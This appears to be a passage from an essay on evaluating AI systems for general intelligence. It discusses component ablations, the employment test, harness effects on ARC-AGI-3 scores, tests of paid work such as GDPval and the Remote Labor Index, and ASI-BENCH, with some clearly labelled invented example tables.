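In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) list six components of true intelligence, including "core directives", which shape how the system organises what it learns, and senses that share one representation of the world. They argue that definitions based on performance give developers no guidance about what to build. Their list does give guidance, but they report no working system. They also offer no independent way to measure the sixth component, the interconnectedness of the other five, so developers who built those five could not tell whether they had the sixth.

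Agreement between lists is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bello and Bringsjord point out that each of ACT-R's memory buffers can hold only one item, while Soar's working memory has no limit. Both diagrams include working memory, but the two systems would differ in what they could process at once.

### Finding out whether a part earns its place

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) distinguishes an agent that has the components from one that uses them coherently, and proposes behavioural criteria for telling the two apart. Researchers can also run an ablation study, in which they remove a component and see what happens.

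In 2023, Voyager's developers tested the Minecraft agent by removing or replacing one component at a time. When they replaced its method for choosing the next task with random choice, it discovered 93% fewer kinds of item. Without the step in which it checked its own work, it discovered 73% fewer. Without its library of saved skills, it progressed as well as the full version at first but levelled off later. A short test would therefore have missed much of the library's value, which suggests that tests that remove memory need to run for a long time.

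Removing one part at a time can also give the wrong answer. These are invented success rates for two versions of the legal assistant:

| Parts included | Version 1: file of past leases and list of drafting rules | Version 2: doubt detector and rule for asking the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| Only the first part | 70% | 40% |
| Only the second part | 70% | 40% |
| Both | 72% | 60% |

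In version 1, removing either part lowers the score by only two points, so each looks almost useless. Removing both lowers it by 32, because each part can largely make up for the loss of the other. In version 2, removing either part lowers the score by 20 points, because noticing doubt and having a rule for asking when in doubt help only when the assistant has both. A developer who started with neither and tried them one at a time would see no gain from the first and probably drop it.

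Version 2 is the strongest reason to design several parts together, because a developer who followed rising scores or added parts one at a time would not find the pair. Experiments might show that Fan and Lan's missing connections are another such case.

A part that helps one model may not help its successor. Sumers and colleagues expected that longer context windows could make separate long-term memories less important, and that better reasoning could replace some hand-written planning code. They also imagined a future model that did everything in their framework inside its own network. Developers therefore have to repeat ablations with each new model. Otherwise, they may keep a part that only slows the system, or drop one that helps only on longer tasks.

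## Testing the complete system

Removing a part from a system reveals that part's importance only if the system would have used it in the test. Similarly, a test reveals a missing ability only when that ability would have helped. Complete jobs are more likely than short tasks to reveal a missing ability, because they require several abilities to work together for a long time and nobody tells the worker which one to use next.

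Suppose two assistants get 99% of steps right when tested on one step at a time. Drafting a complicated lease takes 100 steps, and any uncorrected mistake spoils it. If the first assistant never notices its mistakes, it produces a good lease only 37% of the time. If the second reviews its work and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, it succeeds about 90% of the time. They would score the same on the single-step test because it gave neither a chance to review its work.

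### The employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by doing the complete jobs that people normally do for pay. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The examples in his lecture slides include computer programmer, receptionist, financial examiner and housekeeping cleaner. Cleaning requires a body, so the test covers physical abilities, which Melanie Mitchell says common definitions of AGI later dropped.

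A company could raise the fraction by building a separate machine for each job, but Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any job.

Keeping a job also takes more than completing one task. A receptionist who handled every call well but forgot her instructions overnight would soon lose her job. The employment test would also reveal the legal assistant's forgetfulness if the firm employed it for long enough. Most later tests use single tasks taken from jobs, which is much cheaper but gives up the advantage of testing over time.

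### Should the tools count?

In use, an AI system relies on tools such as a search engine or a file of notes. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, and note that the human brain also has modules. Developers often don't disclose how a system works internally, and outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, the model's score alone wouldn't show how the product performs in use.

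Proponents of testing the complete system admit a drawback. The intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, its score reflects how well it searches.

They don't expect whole-job tests to replace cognitive profiles. They think a profile helps explain why a system fails, while a test on real work is a better guide to whether to deploy it.

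### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games, shows how much the harness can matter. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. To win, the player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess what counts as success and plan how to reach it.

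The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. A system would therefore get stuck if it explored well but couldn't plan, or if it planned well but towards the wrong goal.

The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

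If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores 25% for the level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person, so that one lucky exploit can't distort the result.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A system that matches human efficiency on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it used twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10%.

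Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human figure for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people completed each game. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

Comparing a system with people in this way requires people to play the games. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a similar formula to another benchmark, AGI Maze, but without calibrated human figures. It uses 70% of each maze's step limit instead, so a perfect score there doesn't mean that a system is as efficient as a person.

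### Diagnosing failures from replays

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two later models scored lower, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. These scores give almost no information about what went wrong, but the foundation also records every move, often with the model's reasoning.

For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers examined 160 of these replays. They wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. Three kinds of failure were common:

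- **Seeing an effect but not its use.** Opus 4.7 noticed that one key rotated a container and another poured paint. It never combined them to copy the target picture.
- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout, and wasted its moves testing rules that didn't apply.
- **Winning without understanding.** Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. The model went on clicking targets and never recovered.

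The two models also failed differently. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't stick with it, and returned to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Although the scores look similar, a developer would probably respond to these problems differently.

GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the normal test, so ARC Prize took the model's explanations from a separate run designed to elicit them. These explanations may not match what the model was doing when it got its score.

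### When the harness causes the failure

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a different diagnosis, based on similar replays. It examines GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the foundation's leaderboard. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

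They changed both settings so that the system kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With the same weights, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Much of the apparent inability to learn came from the harness discarding what the model had worked out.

This casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5, because a player that couldn't see its own past reasoning might well keep reopening questions it had already considered. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test, but it published both settings, so others can check the result.

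A harness can also help too much. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Its designers had supplied a strategy that worked in some games but not others. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that one prize-winning team in the foundation's public competition got its best score by switching off its extra machinery.

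### One model, two scores

The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for managing context. For OpenAI's models, this means keeping the hidden reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models:

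| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than it did on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

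Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 percentage points higher than Sol, and changing Astra's harness added another 37 points.

Those 37 points probably have little to do with Astra's ability to work out unfamiliar rules, since it did that almost perfectly with the adapter. On the Standard harness, it also had to decide what to write down, and it lost anything it left out. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness tested Astra under conditions that differed from its training.

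Which score to use depends on the question. A customer will use Astra with OpenAI's context features, so the adapter score is closer to the performance she will get. Using that score also fits Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

In a third harness, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

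Even a score of 99.9% doesn't show whether a system has the ability that the legal assistant lacks. Most games take a person only a few minutes, and a system that forgot everything at the end of each game could still get a perfect score. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours without being given it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games off the public site and made them unlike the public ones. This makes memorising harder, but a company could still generate thousands of other games and train on those. The score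 can't show how much of Astra's improvement came from such practice.

### Tests of paid work

Two tests from autumn 2025 more closely resemble paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval from tasks that experienced professionals based on their own work. Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index from paid projects that freelancers had already completed.

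| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, with 220 used for the main results | 240 |
| Source | 44 occupations with high total wages, in nine large sectors of the US economy | Freelance projects such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis |
| Time a person needs | About 7 hours on average | About 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which | People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
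| Best score at launch | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% accepted (Manus) |
| Later score | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025) |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within weeks of each other, but their launch scores are far apart. Their different scoring scales make the gap look smaller than it is. A system whose work was exactly as good as a professional's might win or tie only a little over half the time on GDPval, but a client should accept nearly all its work on the Remote Labor Index.

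Differences between the tasks explain more of the gap in results. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models produce easily. Many Remote Labor Index projects end in a video, a 3D model or a playable game. To make these, an agent has to use several programs together, then look at or listen to the result to find its own mistakes. Agents often handed in incomplete work or files that wouldn't open. The projects also take longer, so an early mistake can spoil more of the later work.

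GDPval's instructions also make its tasks easier. A typical task comes with the necessary files and a detailed description of what to produce. When OpenAI's researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had to infer what the client wanted.

The scores in the table are old by 2026 standards. The Remote Labor Index figures come from before that year's large gains, so they are a poor guide to current systems. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. In November 2026, OpenAI announced results on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Outsiders don't have the tasks or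 the full scores, so they can't tell how close either model came to professional work.

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval tasks in its own harness, which gives every model web access and a command line. It scores the models with the Elo system from chess, based on how often one beats another. In a June 2026 copy of its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.8 is first with 1890 and GPT-5.5 is second with 1769. On the usual Elo scale, a 121-point lead means winning about two comparisons out of three. This is a fairer way to compare models, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

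Another test in OpenAI's November announcement, Harvey LAB-AA, is closer to the law firm's work. A model receives a detailed brief, finds the relevant facts in several documents and produces a piece of legal work. On the main measure, an assignment scores zero if it contains one serious factual error, such as an invented citation. One weak ability can therefore ruin an otherwise excellent assignment, as it could in practice. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but gives neither pass rate.

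None of these tests reproduces the job Nilsson had in mind. GDPval tasks are separate from one another, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need conversation with the client. In neither does a client come back a month later expecting the system to remember what she disliked, so an assistant with no lasting memory could score 100% on both.

### Taking the instructions away

Detailed instructions can also hide a missing ability, because the person who wrote them has already done part of the work. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-BENCH*, measured this with 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields. They gave AI systems each project in four versions, with the same goal, data and scoring:

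| Version | What the system receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Full method, with steps and settings | 50.91 |
| B2 | Only the general method | 29.10 |
| B3 | Only the goal and the data | 26.62 |
| B4 | The same as B3, plus irrelevant information | 26.99 |

In one project, the system has to use past measurements of a physical process to predict how it will develop. In B1, the system receives the governing equation and a procedure for solving it. In B2, it receives only the type of equation and some suitable techniques. In B3, it has to find an equation that fits the measurements, choose a way to solve it and check the prediction.

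The scores are averages over 18 combinations of model and harness. Most of the drop came from removing the detailed procedure. Also removing the method's name lowered scores by only about 2.5 more points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems' main weakness is turning a method into a working procedure, rather than choosing the method. Irrelevant information made almost no difference.

This diagnosis is more specific than a single score could provide, but the result may have another explanation. The full instructions include settings that the researchers chose, and a system without them may make different but reasonable choices and score worse. Human scientists might lose points in the same way, but the published results include only AI systems. The systems also averaged only about half the available points on B1, where they had the whole procedure, so many of their problems lay in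 carrying it out.

The strongest combination, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored 71.78 with full instructions and 51.60 with only the goal and the data. Withholding the method's name did not lower its score. Zhou and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, so current systems may depend less on instructions.

The harness affected scores here too, though not always. Averaged over the four versions, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 scored 19.72 in Moonshot's own harness and 27.34 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The newer Kimi K3 scored about the same in both, at 36.22 and 37.09.

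A law firm could use this method on its assistant by having a lawyer request three leases. She would list every relevant rule in the first request, say only that the firm's usual rules apply in the second, and just ask for a lease in the third. If quality fell at the second request, the assistant could follow the rules but couldn't recall them or work them out from past leases. If it fell only at the third, the assistant could recall the rules or work them out, but didn't apply them without a reminder.

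### What a score leaves open

Failure on a whole job doesn't show which ability a system lacks. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, although its low score had looked like a failure of reasoning or learning. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent might spoil an animation because it planned poorly, had poor visual perception or didn't know how to use a program.

A pass is ambiguous too. The system may have used one ability to make up for another, which might not work on longer or different tasks. Or it may have been lucky, as Opus 4.7 was when it won a level with the wrong theory.

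The choice of tasks also reflects what people pay for. GDPval covers occupations selected by their total wages, and the Remote Labor Index contains work that freelancers sell online and graders can inspect. These are sensible ways to estimate economic effects, but a test of paid work can miss an ability that is useful mainly in unpaid work, such as bringing up a child, or in jobs that nobody has thought of yet. If developers neglect an ability because no customer asks for it, a sample of customers' requests is unlikely to reveal the omission. The grading of whole jobs can also be faulty, as it was in the coding benchmarks, and auditing a 30-hour project costs more than auditing a short question.

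### Combining whole jobs, profiles and the removal of tools

Testers can resolve some of this ambiguity by using several kinds of test together. Suppose a firm tries seven assistants. For each one, it obtains a memory score from a cognitive profile, measured with the assistant's notes switched off and a gap of one day. It then gives the assistant three months of connected legal work, once with its usual tools and once without notes, and counts the leases that pass review. These figures are invented:

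| Assistant | Memory score (percentile of people) | Leases passed, usual tools | Leases passed, notes off | What the pattern implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80th | 90% | 88% | The assistant remembers well without its notes |
| B | 5th | 90% | 35% | Notes make up for a missing memory, at least for three months |
| C | 5th | 90% | 89% | This work doesn't need lasting memory, so passing says nothing about it |
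| D | 80th | 90% | 35% | Memory lasts a day but not three months, and notes fill the gap |
| E | 5th | 35% | 34% | Poor memory may be the cause, and notes don't make up for it |
| F | 80th | 35% | 34% | The cause is probably another ability, or a failure to use abilities together |
| G | 80th | 35% | 70% | The notes do harm, perhaps by preserving outdated rules |

The first four assistants pass the same number of leases with their usual tools, so a whole-job test alone would rate them the same. B, C and E have the same memory score, so a profile alone couldn't separate them, although the firm could use B and C but not E.

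Assistant E needs one more test, in which the lawyer pastes every relevant correction into her request. If it then passes 90% of leases, memory was the problem. If it still passes only 35%, better memory wouldn't help until the developer fixed something else. For F, the developer could check the rest of the profile and read the replays to find where the work first went wrong.

The firm would need many leases and several runs to trust these patterns. With 40 leases, the difference between A's two results is less than one lease. Switching off the notes can also disrupt a model trained to work with them. It may waste time looking for a file that isn't there, just as GPT-6 Astra had to play without the retained reasoning it was used to. Some of B's fall from 90% to 35% could come from that disruption. To find out how much, the developer could train a copy of B to work without notes and give it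 the same three months of leases.
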